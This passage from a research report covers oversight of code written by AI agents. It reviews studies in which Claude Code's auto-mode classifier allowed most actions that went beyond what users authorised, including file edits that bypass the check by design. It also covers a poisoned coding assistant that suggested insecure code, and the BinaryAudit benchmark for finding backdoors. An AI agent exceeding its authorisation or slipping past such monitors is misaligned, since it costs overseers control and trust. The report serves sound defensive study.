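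People may have relaxed because they had already set rules. The result could also arise because the group saw prompts only for actions that their own rules sent back to them, or because Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment. Still, the result does not support the idea that fewer prompts automatically lead to more careful reading.

### Independent tests of auto mode

Two independent teams have tested auto mode on harder cases than the August experiment, and it did considerably worse. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. One was to cancel a stale computing job when other people's jobs had very similar names. Across all the requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had requested. Auto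 mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%.

Some of these actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. The classifier still missed 70.3% of those that did reach it, and it blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing this miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they built their test around the cases where authorisation is hardest to judge. Their results fit Anthropic's diagnosis that the classifier is poor at judging what the user has agreed to. They tested the system as it was in April, before the changes that followed Apollo's trial.

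*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a different weakness: a command's text may not show what the command will do. The same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the contents of a file it uses. Even a careful reader can't tell from the command alone which files it will delete.

Under auto mode, 14.8% of a general set of 682 risky tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% of 102 tasks in which the harm was inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Auto mode blocked harmless versions of those tools 3.9% of the time. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design, not the exact product that Anthropic's customers use.

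Wu, Chen and colleagues then replaced auto mode's check with one that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and reports which files the command changed and what it tried to send out. A model uses that report to allow or block the command. With the same agent and the same model making the decisions, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the general tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the others.

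The large improvement came from giving the model something to compare. A list of the files that changed can show that a deployment tool overwrote source code, even if nothing in the command or the tool's name suggests it. The method is limited because a program may behave differently when it runs again, and the researchers did not test the method against an attacker trying to defeat it.

### The harmful line still reaches code review

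These checks would do little about the harmful line in the importer. The classifier never checks it because it arrives as an edit to a project file. Running the importer in isolation might not reveal it either, because the line does nothing harmful until somebody uploads the specially prepared archive.

In Ji and colleagues' test, 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, and 51 of those went beyond what the user had authorised. In many cases, the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job and changed the underlying file directly. Auto mode allowed all 51 by design, because the exemption covers edits to project files.

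Before auto mode, Claude Code asked for permission to modify files as well as to run commands. Auto mode therefore removes one point at which the user might have noticed the line. The loss is probably small, since people rarely refuse prompts, but the August experiment didn't measure it because it tested commands, not edits.

The exemption relies on people reviewing the edits later, and reviewers show signs of fatigue here too. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from AI agents. Across their 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last. The average number of comments per review on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

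Reviewers may have been right to become more trusting, because the agents could have improved over the seven months of the study. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality and make no causal claim. They found that approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. They think habituation fits the fall in comments better than justified trust does. But someone who finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how closely anyone read the code.

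## Developers reviewing code with planted security flaws

Several experiments have given developers code with flaws the researchers already knew about, then counted how many the developers missed. GitHub's records can't provide this count because they contain reviewers' comments but not the flaws they missed.

### Thirty hired reviewers

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security problems. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection, where an attacker types part of a database command into an input field and the program runs it. None of the developers found all seven. According to the Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, which covers the same experiment, overall effectiveness was low and varied a lot among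 reviewers.

Neither experience nor education predicted who did well, so giving the review to the most senior developer might not have helped. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may have been more willing to report suspicions without being better at telling flawed code from sound code.

These 30 people at least knew they were looking for security problems. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182, and found that most don't immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review.

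### A missing check that few people noticed

In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested what people notice when nobody has mentioned security. Their 146 participants, 105 of whom had programmed professionally for at least three years, each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers had removed a check on user input and used two versions of the flaw.

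In one version, the program pasted the user's input straight into a database command, which allows SQL injection. In the other, an employee buying extra days of holiday could enter a negative number, and the program would pay them instead of charging them. Both flaws have the same root cause and a similar fix, and reviewers could find either from the code on the screen.

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what or where it was. Those who thought they had missed it could look again.

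| Flaw | Reviewers | Found before the warning | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Missing quantity check | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

The paper's statement that developers were "seven times more likely" to find the SQL injection compares odds (the number who found it divided by the number who didn't). The share of reviewers who found it differed by a factor of about three.

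Braz and colleagues attribute the difference to how visible the attack scenario is. SQL injection is a textbook example, and a programmer who has seen it before can recognise the risky pattern in the code. Participants who found it mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had met it in their work. The missing quantity check has no such pattern, so a reviewer has to think of entering a negative number and work out what would happen. Those who found the flaw often said that they routinely check what users can enter.

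The warning helped, but most people who had missed a vulnerability still didn't find it. After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the quantity check. Eight people said afterwards that they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that bug to check that participants were making an effort, and about half the participants found it. Finding the bug had no significant effect on whether someone found the vulnerability, so it probably wasn't a major distraction overall.

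The experiment had no group that reread the code without a warning, so some of the 20 late discoveries could have come from the second reading alone. But nobody reported the ordinary bug for the first time on the second reading. This suggests the warning changed what people looked for without making them more careful in general, although some may have noticed the bug and not bothered to report it.

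Ordinary reviewers may do worse than these figures suggest, because the researchers excluded people who skipped or skimmed the first review, and everyone they kept had written at least one comment. Duma and colleagues' GitHub data include many approvals with no comments, which would not have qualified for this study.

### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

A follow-up experiment separated the effect of an instruction from that of a second reading. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 150 participants into four groups and gave them all the same 160-line change to a website's registration system. The change had two flaws. It could write users' private details to a log file after a database error, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly.

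One group received no special instruction, and the other three learned at the start that the review was about security. Two of those three also had a checklist. The general checklist had 22 questions, and the tailored one had only the 7 relevant to the change. Both included questions that pointed to the two flaws.

| Group | Found private details in the log | Found the outdated password protection |
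|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Reviewers found many more of the flaws when asked for a security review, which is strong evidence that many of the misses in the first group came from people looking for other things. One reviewer in that group said afterwards that they had been concentrating on the code's structure and readability. But even with the instruction, more than half the reviewers missed the private details in the log.

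The checklists made no significant difference. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the participants' explanations suggest why there was no large benefit. A question about the password method can't help someone who believes MD5 is safe, and a few participants said they had read the checklist only after the review or ignored it. Even so, 32 of the 76 people who had a checklist considered it helpful.

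A one-sentence instruction takes almost no effort to add, so teams have good reason to try it. However, it may work less well when used routinely. These participants read it once, before reviewing code that did contain flaws. A reviewer who sees the same sentence above hundreds of harmless changes may stop acting on it, much as Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

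Every change in both experiments contained a vulnerability, so the results can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate for whole changes. The security instruction may also have led people to object to more harmless code. If so, some of the improvement would come with a loss of precision.

### Longer changes and later files

The changes in these experiments were much smaller than the 3,000-line importer, as is typical of the field. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), for example, used about 100 lines across seven files. Researchers keep the code short partly because volunteers give up on long reviews.

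The evidence that longer changes are harder to review therefore comes largely from other kinds of study. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a 2017 paper and a 2019 paper that both found review is more effective on smaller changes. It also cites a developer who said they couldn't review more than 50 lines well.

Where a flaw appears in the change can matter too. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, and most people start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects and found that files near the top received more comments. The pattern remained after they controlled for other differences, such as the number of lines changed in each file.

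They then tested whether position affects what people catch. They asked 106 developers to review five short files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. They reversed the order in half the design, so each bug came first for some participants and last for others. Neither bug was a security flaw, and the participants didn't know there were any bugs.

Reviewers' odds of finding one bug, a condition that left out a customer level, were 64% lower when its file came last. For example, if 50% of reviewers found such a bug in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. Position made no detectable difference for the other bug, a missing command that should have ended one branch of the code. Fregnan and colleagues found that the first and last files were on participants' screens for significantly different lengths of time. The 64% figure is a poor guide to flaws in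 general because the effect appeared for only one of two bugs, but it is striking that any effect appeared with only five files of about 50 lines.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect on a larger scale, in 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. They treated a file's involvement in a later bug fix as a sign that reviewers might have missed something. The share of files involved in a later fix rose only from 56.7% in first place to 61.5% in thirtieth place. This measure is crude, because it counts more than half of all the files as having had a missed bug, and some of the fixes probably had nothing to do with the change under review.

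Size had a much clearer effect on reviewers' comments. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of any given file getting a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate held throughout, a file in a 40-file change like the importer would have about one fifteenth the odds of getting a comment that it would have in a ten-file change.

Changes of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, while very small and very large changes had higher rates. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context. They also found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a later fix. Reviewers may comment most on code that is already difficult, so a long discussion is not good evidence that a file is safe.

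### An assistant that suggested insecure code

The developers in the experiments described so far were reviewing a stranger's code. Someone who uses an AI tool also has to judge code that they requested and want to work. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, using tools that look primitive today. They trained an AI coding assistant to suggest insecure code for certain tasks, an attack known as poisoning, and didn't tell participants.

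The 30 participants were professional developers from three companies. Ten used a coding assistant that wrote code from a description, ten used one that only completed what they were typing, and ten had no assistant. All of them could search the web. The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database and find a domain name's IP address.

The table shows how many developers in each group produced each flaw, with the number who had accepted it from the assistant in brackets.

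| Flaw in the finished code | Assistant that wrote code | Assistant that completed code | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption method | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Unsafe system command | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

The database task provides no evidence that the poisoned assistant did harm, since almost everyone without it wrote the same kind of flaw. On the other tasks, the developers whose assistant wrote code for them did clearly worse than those without one. They typically skimmed the suggestion, ran it and submitted it if the output was right. Four of them weren't confident they understood their own code.

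The developers without an assistant weren't necessarily more careful. Several copied the same web page's example, which happened to use secure encryption. The only one who avoided SQL injection said this was an accident of editing the code until the errors went away. Much of the difference between the groups therefore reflects the quality of the sources they copied from.

Twelve participants worked in security, and they did no better than the others at avoiding the poisoned suggestions. Most told the researchers afterwards that they already knew about the risks, but they had concentrated on finishing a working program in the time available. *Less is More* had a similar result, in that people found many more flaws once they had a reason to think about security. However, with only four security specialists in each group, the study could not have detected a moderate advantage.

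The study has other limits. Participants received $12 for doing tasks unrelated to their jobs. The assistant was also much weaker than a current agent and suggested only a few lines at a time. Participants could have read each suggestion in full within a minute or so, so length can't explain why they accepted the flaws.

Even people who know a short snippet contains a flaw have difficulty recognising it. Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, asking them to point out the vulnerable lines in two snippets. About 41% found the flaw in one and 18% the flaw in the other, but only 8% found both.

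### Reviewing code that an AI is known to have written

Spinellis warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its work too little. If knowing that an AI wrote the code were enough to cause this bias, an "AI-generated" label should make reviewers less careful. Two experiments from 2026 varied the label, and neither found that it did.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), participants reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with planted faults, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. For some participants, parts of the code had a label crediting an invented AI tool. People spent longer on the labelled code but didn't scrutinise it differently.

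*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant reviewed four code snippets, three with planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the code's author appeared to have used AI and whether the author was presented as a junior or a very senior engineer. The author's seniority biased ratings of the same code, but the AI label didn't.

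These results don't rule out Spinellis's other concern, that code from a language model tends to look right even when it is wrong, because changing a label doesn't change the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists another experiment with a similar design, in which 385 developers judged correct and incorrect revisions under human or AI labels. No published experiment appears to have measured how often people catch a flaw that a current agent has deliberately put into a long pull request.

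In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code, and only 56% said they inspect diffs. But 57% said they pay more attention to whether a pull request is unnecessarily large or complex when it contains a lot of AI-written code, which is sensible given the evidence on size.

Maintainers also seem to be more cautious when a change is visibly about security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) finds this in more than 33,000 pull requests by agents, roughly 4% of which concerned security. But the importer is a feature for uploading documents, so a maintainer may well not see it as a security change.

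### From ordinary-looking flaws to backdoors

Almost all the flaws in these experiments look like mistakes that programmers commonly make by accident. Even in Oh and colleagues' study, where the assistant was designed to suggest flawed code, the flaws were common errors. How well the results apply to backdoors therefore depends on how closely the backdoors resemble such errors.

These results apply most directly to the deniable backdoor that Thomas and Francillon describe, which looks like a bug. It gives a reviewer no more evidence than a real bug does, so there is no reason to expect a higher detection rate. The true rate could well be lower, because an attacker has no reason to plant flaws that reviewers can easily find. Braz and colleagues chose well-known flaws for their 2022 experiment and made sure that people could find them. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found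 both flaws.

The results are much weaker evidence about how well developers spot code that has no innocent purpose, like the malicious code attached to the bug fix in July. Catching the negative number of holidays requires imagining something that isn't written down, and a person who is bad at that could still be good at noticing a line that doesn't belong.

People miss more of what they rarely see. Everyone in the experiments by Braz and her colleagues received code with a vulnerability, whereas a developer at work may review code for years without encountering a backdoor.

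### Several reviewers, tests and familiar code

These experiments tested one person at a time, with unfamiliar code and no other checks. A real team often has several reviewers, automated tests and people who know the project, so it may catch a flaw that most individuals miss.

Adding reviewers improves the chance of catching a flaw. If each reviewer has a 21% chance of noticing the missing quantity check, there is a 51% chance that at least one of three independent reviewers will. The instruction makes a larger difference in a group. At the rates in the 2022 experiment, three reviewers would catch the private details in the log about 9% of the time without the instruction and about 85% of the time with it. The 9% figure is very uncertain because only one person without the instruction found the flaw.

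Real reviewers are rarely so independent. Members of a team often have similar training and so similar gaps in their knowledge, and a reviewer may read a change less closely after seeing that a colleague has approved it. Each extra reader also has to spend time on the review, which is why the 2013 experiment led its researchers to consider manual review potentially expensive and impractical.

Evidence from real projects is mixed. Braz and colleagues cite several studies, including one of more than 3,000 open-source projects, that linked more reviews and reviewers to better security. They also cite a study of Google's Chromium browser that contradicted this link, and another in which only about 1% of Chromium review comments concerned possible security flaws. Correlations between review and security can mislead in either direction, since a careful project may have both more reviewers and better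 programmers, while risky code may attract more reviewers.

Reviewers in real teams do catch vulnerabilities. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from 10 open-source projects, identified 413 vulnerable changes and concluded that review can find common types of vulnerability. These figures don't give a detection rate, because the total number of vulnerable changes is unknown. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught security defects with reviews that missed them. They note that many projects with compulsory review still release a large number of vulnerabilities.

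Tests that include attacks can catch flaws that reviewers miss when reading the code. In the Berkeley dissertation's comparison of nine programs written to the same specification, code review and penetration testing, where a tester attacks the running program, complemented each other. Ordinary functional tests help much less, because programs can work and still be insecure, as in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

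Knowledge of the project is the hardest part of the reply to assess, because the researchers deliberately used code nobody had seen before. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that people may pay more attention to software they are responsible for. Someone who works on the holiday program every day might also know that employees can type in the number themselves. This advantage shrinks with agents, because the developer who asked for the importer may know the rest of the website very well but has never seen these 3,000 lines.

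The reply also depends on the team using its safeguards, but Duma and colleagues found that people review only a small minority of agents' pull requests. Half of the 203 developers in the 2026 survey said they require an additional human review for high-risk changes, but this helps only if someone recognises the change as high-risk before the review begins.

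## People watching for rare targets over long periods

Psychologists have spent more than 75 years studying how people watch for rare targets, mostly with radar screens, X-rays and simple shapes.

At least three effects can cause people to miss rare targets over long periods, though people often blame fatigue for every miss. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection the longer someone keeps watching. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets because they are rare. Automation bias is the excessive trust in automated systems that Spinellis warns about. A developer could miss the harmful line in the importer after two hours of reading, or because they have never seen a backdoor in years of reviewing, or because an AI reviewer has already passed the change. A break would probably help only in the first case.

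### Watching for too long

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more signs of German submarines as their watch went on, although they were well trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test that Mackworth published in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step per second, and 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step. Participants watched for up to two hours and reported the skips.

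In a test where people watched a pointer for occasional skips, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Skips made up about 1% of the pointer's movements throughout the test, so the decline can't have come from targets becoming rarer. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Participants who got a phone call after an hour encouraging them to try harder also improved sharply, but warning other participants to expect more skips at a certain point had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as an interruption, which suggests that the break in routine helped more than the encouragement.

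Later studies found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. On average, sensitivity, the ability to distinguish targets from everything else, fell by 0.71 standard deviations between the start and end of a session. That is a substantial fall, but it can't be converted directly into a share of targets missed. The average fall ranged from 0.38 to 0.91 across kinds of task, excluding a category with only one condition.

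Some researchers doubt that sensitivity falls over a long watch. People may miss more targets because they can no longer distinguish them, or because they now want stronger evidence before reporting one. A stricter standard should also reduce false alarms, but people in these experiments often make so few that the number can hardly fall. Misses then rise without a matching drop in false alarms, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to watch for the names of four-legged animals, adding the names of other animals as lures to produce more false alarms. When they compared only the targets and the lures, they found that people still adopted a stricter standard but did not lose sensitivity.

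Klein and Feltmate accept the warning about measurement but think that ruling out a loss of sensitivity in every situation goes too far. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, in *Advances in vigilance research* (September 2026), still called the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but treated its cause as an open question.

The decline doesn't always appear. In several experiments that the National Academies' chapter reviews, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Teichner (1972) reviewed 37 studies and found that detection depended mainly on how well people did at the start. Anthropic's testers also started low, refusing only 17% of the dangerous commands before the rate fell to 5%.

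### Missing things because they are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) varied how often a target appeared in a simulated baggage-screening task. Other researchers have since found the same pattern in hospitals and in a baggage-screening game:

| Who searched | Misses when targets were rare | Misses when targets were more common |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, simulated baggage | 30% (1% prevalence) | 7% (50% prevalence) |
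| Radiologists, mammograms | 30% (normal clinical work) | 12% (50% prevalence) |
| Players of a baggage game | 73% (items in under 0.15% of bags) | 8% (items in over 1% of bags) |

The radiologists' results are the most persuasive because the same cancers were used both when cancer was rare and when it was common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a special session, where half had cancer. The miss rates in the table come from *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* (2013). Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since a special session also lacks the interruptions of a working day and may make people more careful.

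Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the game's 78 forbidden items were extremely rare. Players kept finding other forbidden items but still missed the ones they hardly ever saw. The rare and common items were different objects, so the rare ones may also have been harder to recognise. Even so, the result raises the possibility that a developer who finds ordinary bugs every day could still be poor at finding backdoors.

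Sawyer and Hancock's (2018) email experiment is the closest match to checking useful work. Participants did simulated clerical work, handling 300 emails that contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the participant, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, so each halving of the attack rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

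Sawyer and Hancock conclude that better automatic filters make people worse at noticing the attacks that get through, because those attacks become rarer. The evidence is thin. Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019) notes that the participants were 33 students. If a third of them were in the 1% condition, with three attacks each, that group would have received only about 33 attacks in total.

The prevalence effect also has exceptions. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. In other experiments, people who were used to answering "nothing there" sometimes pressed the button too fast and knew at once they had made a mistake. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts that this explains some of the results.

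### Why rarity causes misses

The usual explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare is that they give up searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they say they have found one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) credits this explanation to Wolfe and Van Wert. People's ability to distinguish a target from a harmless item often stays the same.

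*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 students looked for a T or an O among 24 similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the pictures, and the students missed 32% of the targets. In about 18% of the pictures with a target, they never looked at it, and in about 14% they looked straight at it and still answered that there was none. When a picture had no target, they typically looked at 16 or 17 of the 24 letters before giving up.

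Wanting stronger evidence is partly reasonable. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such judgements, a reviewer who sees evidence *x* keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest by calling an item harmful only when

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{harmful})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

Here *p* is the prevalence. If both mistakes are equally bad, then at 50% prevalence, a harmful item only has to be more likely than a harmless one to produce the evidence to justify flagging an item. At 1%, it has to be 99 times as likely.

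Suppose a reviewer catches 84% of harmful items at 50% prevalence, with a false-alarm rate of 16%. If the evidence follows the usual bell curves, the same reviewer applying this rule at 1% prevalence would catch only about 10%, with almost no false alarms. Real people don't become nearly that strict. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best standard at 1% would be the same as it was at 50%. A missed backdoor may easily be that bad, but the developer who missed it may never find out, whereas a false alarm annoys a colleague the same day.

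Two recent studies complicate this explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly when their attention has drifted. If they are right, rarity and time on task may both cause misses partly by letting attention drift. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found the effect when people learned after each picture whether they had been right, but not when they got no feedback. Code reviewers seldom get such feedback, so they might avoid the effect, but radiologists seldom get it straight away either, and they missed many more cancers in their normal work.

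### Trusting an automatic check

Radiologists also took part in one of the clearest experiments on automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but which the researchers had written. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category on a standard scale of suspicion.

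| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The figures somewhat overstate the harm, because correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists and raised the numbers in the middle column. A fairer baseline would be the same radiologists working without AI.

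*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 23.3% of the time, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63.3% of the time in both conditions. With so few readers, the difference between the experience groups is uncertain. The AI's mistakes were also false alarms, whereas the danger in code review is that an AI reviewer approves a harmful change.

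These results are consistent with the experiments in which an "AI-generated" label did not change how carefully reviewers checked code. The label identified the code's author, whereas Dratsch's radiologists received an answer to the question they were supposed to judge. A developer is in a similar position to the radiologists after an AI reviewer has approved a pull request.

### Remedies and their results

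Breaks have the best record of reducing the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's half-hour rest helped, and Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

The effect of rarity has been harder to remove. Becker and colleagues list studies in which it persisted even though researchers made people wait before answering, split each picture into two halves, or used an eye tracker to show people which parts they hadn't looked at. Asking people to pick the item most like the target removed the effect, but it produces a false alarm in every picture without a target. When another team then asked people whether the item they chose really was a target, the effect came back.

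Inserting test items has worked better. Many countries require a version of this at airports, where software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. Airports use it mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker and colleagues tested whether such items also help people find real targets. In the eye-tracking experiment, adding 50 test pictures to a block of 150 raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

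The improvement depended on what the test items contained. In another experiment, with 160 students, some participants searched for both letters but saw only one of them in the test pictures. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggests this was because the test items drew people's eyes towards shapes like the ones they had been tested on, without making them search more of the picture. If code review works the same way, planting examples of SQL injection would help reviewers find SQL injection but do little to help them find an unfamiliar backdoor.

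The share of test pictures in that block was also large, at a quarter, and a hospital or a software team could hardly match it. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did no better than having two people read each mammogram. *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* reports a worse result. Its participants had to respond to occasional red circles while watching for something else. This narrowed the gap in detection between rare and common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones.

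Feedback can change how readily people report a target without making them better at recognising one. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training search 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer. After each block, some participants were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell cancers from normal mammograms didn't change. False feedback about both misses and false alarms increased false alarms without reducing misses. In a later experiment, stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce misses, and this is easier to do without deceiving people.

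The evidence on second readers is mixed, and Becker's and Kunar's teams cite the same 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues for opposite conclusions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* matches Becker's reading. It reports that, of the seven changes Wolfe's team tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

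How many targets a team misses depends heavily on how it combines its reviewers' answers. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) pooled up to seven people's judgements of each image. Pooling generally reduced mistakes, but the prevalence effect remained, and in one condition with 10% prevalence pooling made misses more common. Individuals in that condition missed more than half the targets, so the majority usually missed them too. If three independent reviewers each miss 60% of backdoors, a majority vote misses about 65%. Blocking a change whenever any reviewer objects reduces that to about 22% but causes more false alarms.

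### From pictures to code

Nearly all these tasks are quick and visual. Even the "cognitive" tasks in the 1995 meta-analysis were things like spotting a zero among blurred digits. Reviewing code or a report means working out what something does, so the percentages can't apply to that work. Some of the effects probably transfer better than others.

The vigilance decrement is the finding most doubtful for code review, because a line of code stays on the screen, while a skipped step on Mackworth's clock is gone in a second. Klein and Feltmate report that Donald Broadbent, reviewing the field in 1971, found no decline in detection when the signal stayed visible. Developers can also stop and reread. They may still tire, but there is little support for applying the half-hour limit for radar operators to code review.

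The prevalence effect is more likely to carry over to code review, because mammograms and X-rays stay visible, as code does, and the searcher decides when to stop. A developer reviewing 3,000 lines makes the same decision. The developer's job is harder in one respect, because nobody can say what the harmful line will look like, whereas Becker's students knew they were looking for a T or an O.

Direct evidence about reasoning over text is scarce. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which the researchers had planted errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors and did about as badly with missing information as with false statements. This confirms that experts miss many errors in plausible AI-written text, but the results don't separate the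 effects of rarity, time and trust in the AI.

To separate them, researchers would have to vary how often harmful changes appear while people review realistic code. No such experiment appears to have been published. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a suitable design, but its reviewer is an AI that checks short financial briefs containing either no error or one planted wrong figure. The researchers can set the error rate, tell the AI that rate, and count how many figures it looks up.

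## AI agents searching large programs for a few planted lines

AI agents can read code far faster than people and at any hour, so they are an obvious substitute for tired reviewers. In February 2026, the software company Quesma published BinaryAudit, which tests whether agents can find a backdoor in a program with hundreds or thousands of functions. The best model located 49% of the backdoors, although the testers had made little effort to hide them.

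### How BinaryAudit works

In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors by hand to four open-source programs: a web server, a server that hands out network addresses, a remote-login server and a load balancer, which spreads traffic across several machines. They then compiled the programs, turning readable source code into instructions for a processor, and gave the agents only the compiled versions.

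Compiling removes most of what makes code readable, usually including the names of functions and variables, and rearranges the rest to run faster. The agents had free tools, such as the US National Security Agency's Ghidra, that translate the compiled program back into rough code. In most tasks, an agent had to say whether the program contained a backdoor and give the address of the function that held it. In a few tasks, it received three programs and only had to pick out the altered ones. This was no easier, although the researchers had expected it to be.

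Asking for the address makes the test stricter than one that measures only detection. An agent that rightly suspected a backdoor but pointed to the wrong function failed, and an agent couldn't pass by answering "yes" every time.

Quesma keeps a public ranking in *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, which on 23 November 2026 covered 26 models and 33 tasks. These models each set a new best score:

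| Model | Developer | Released | Backdoors found and located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | 26% |
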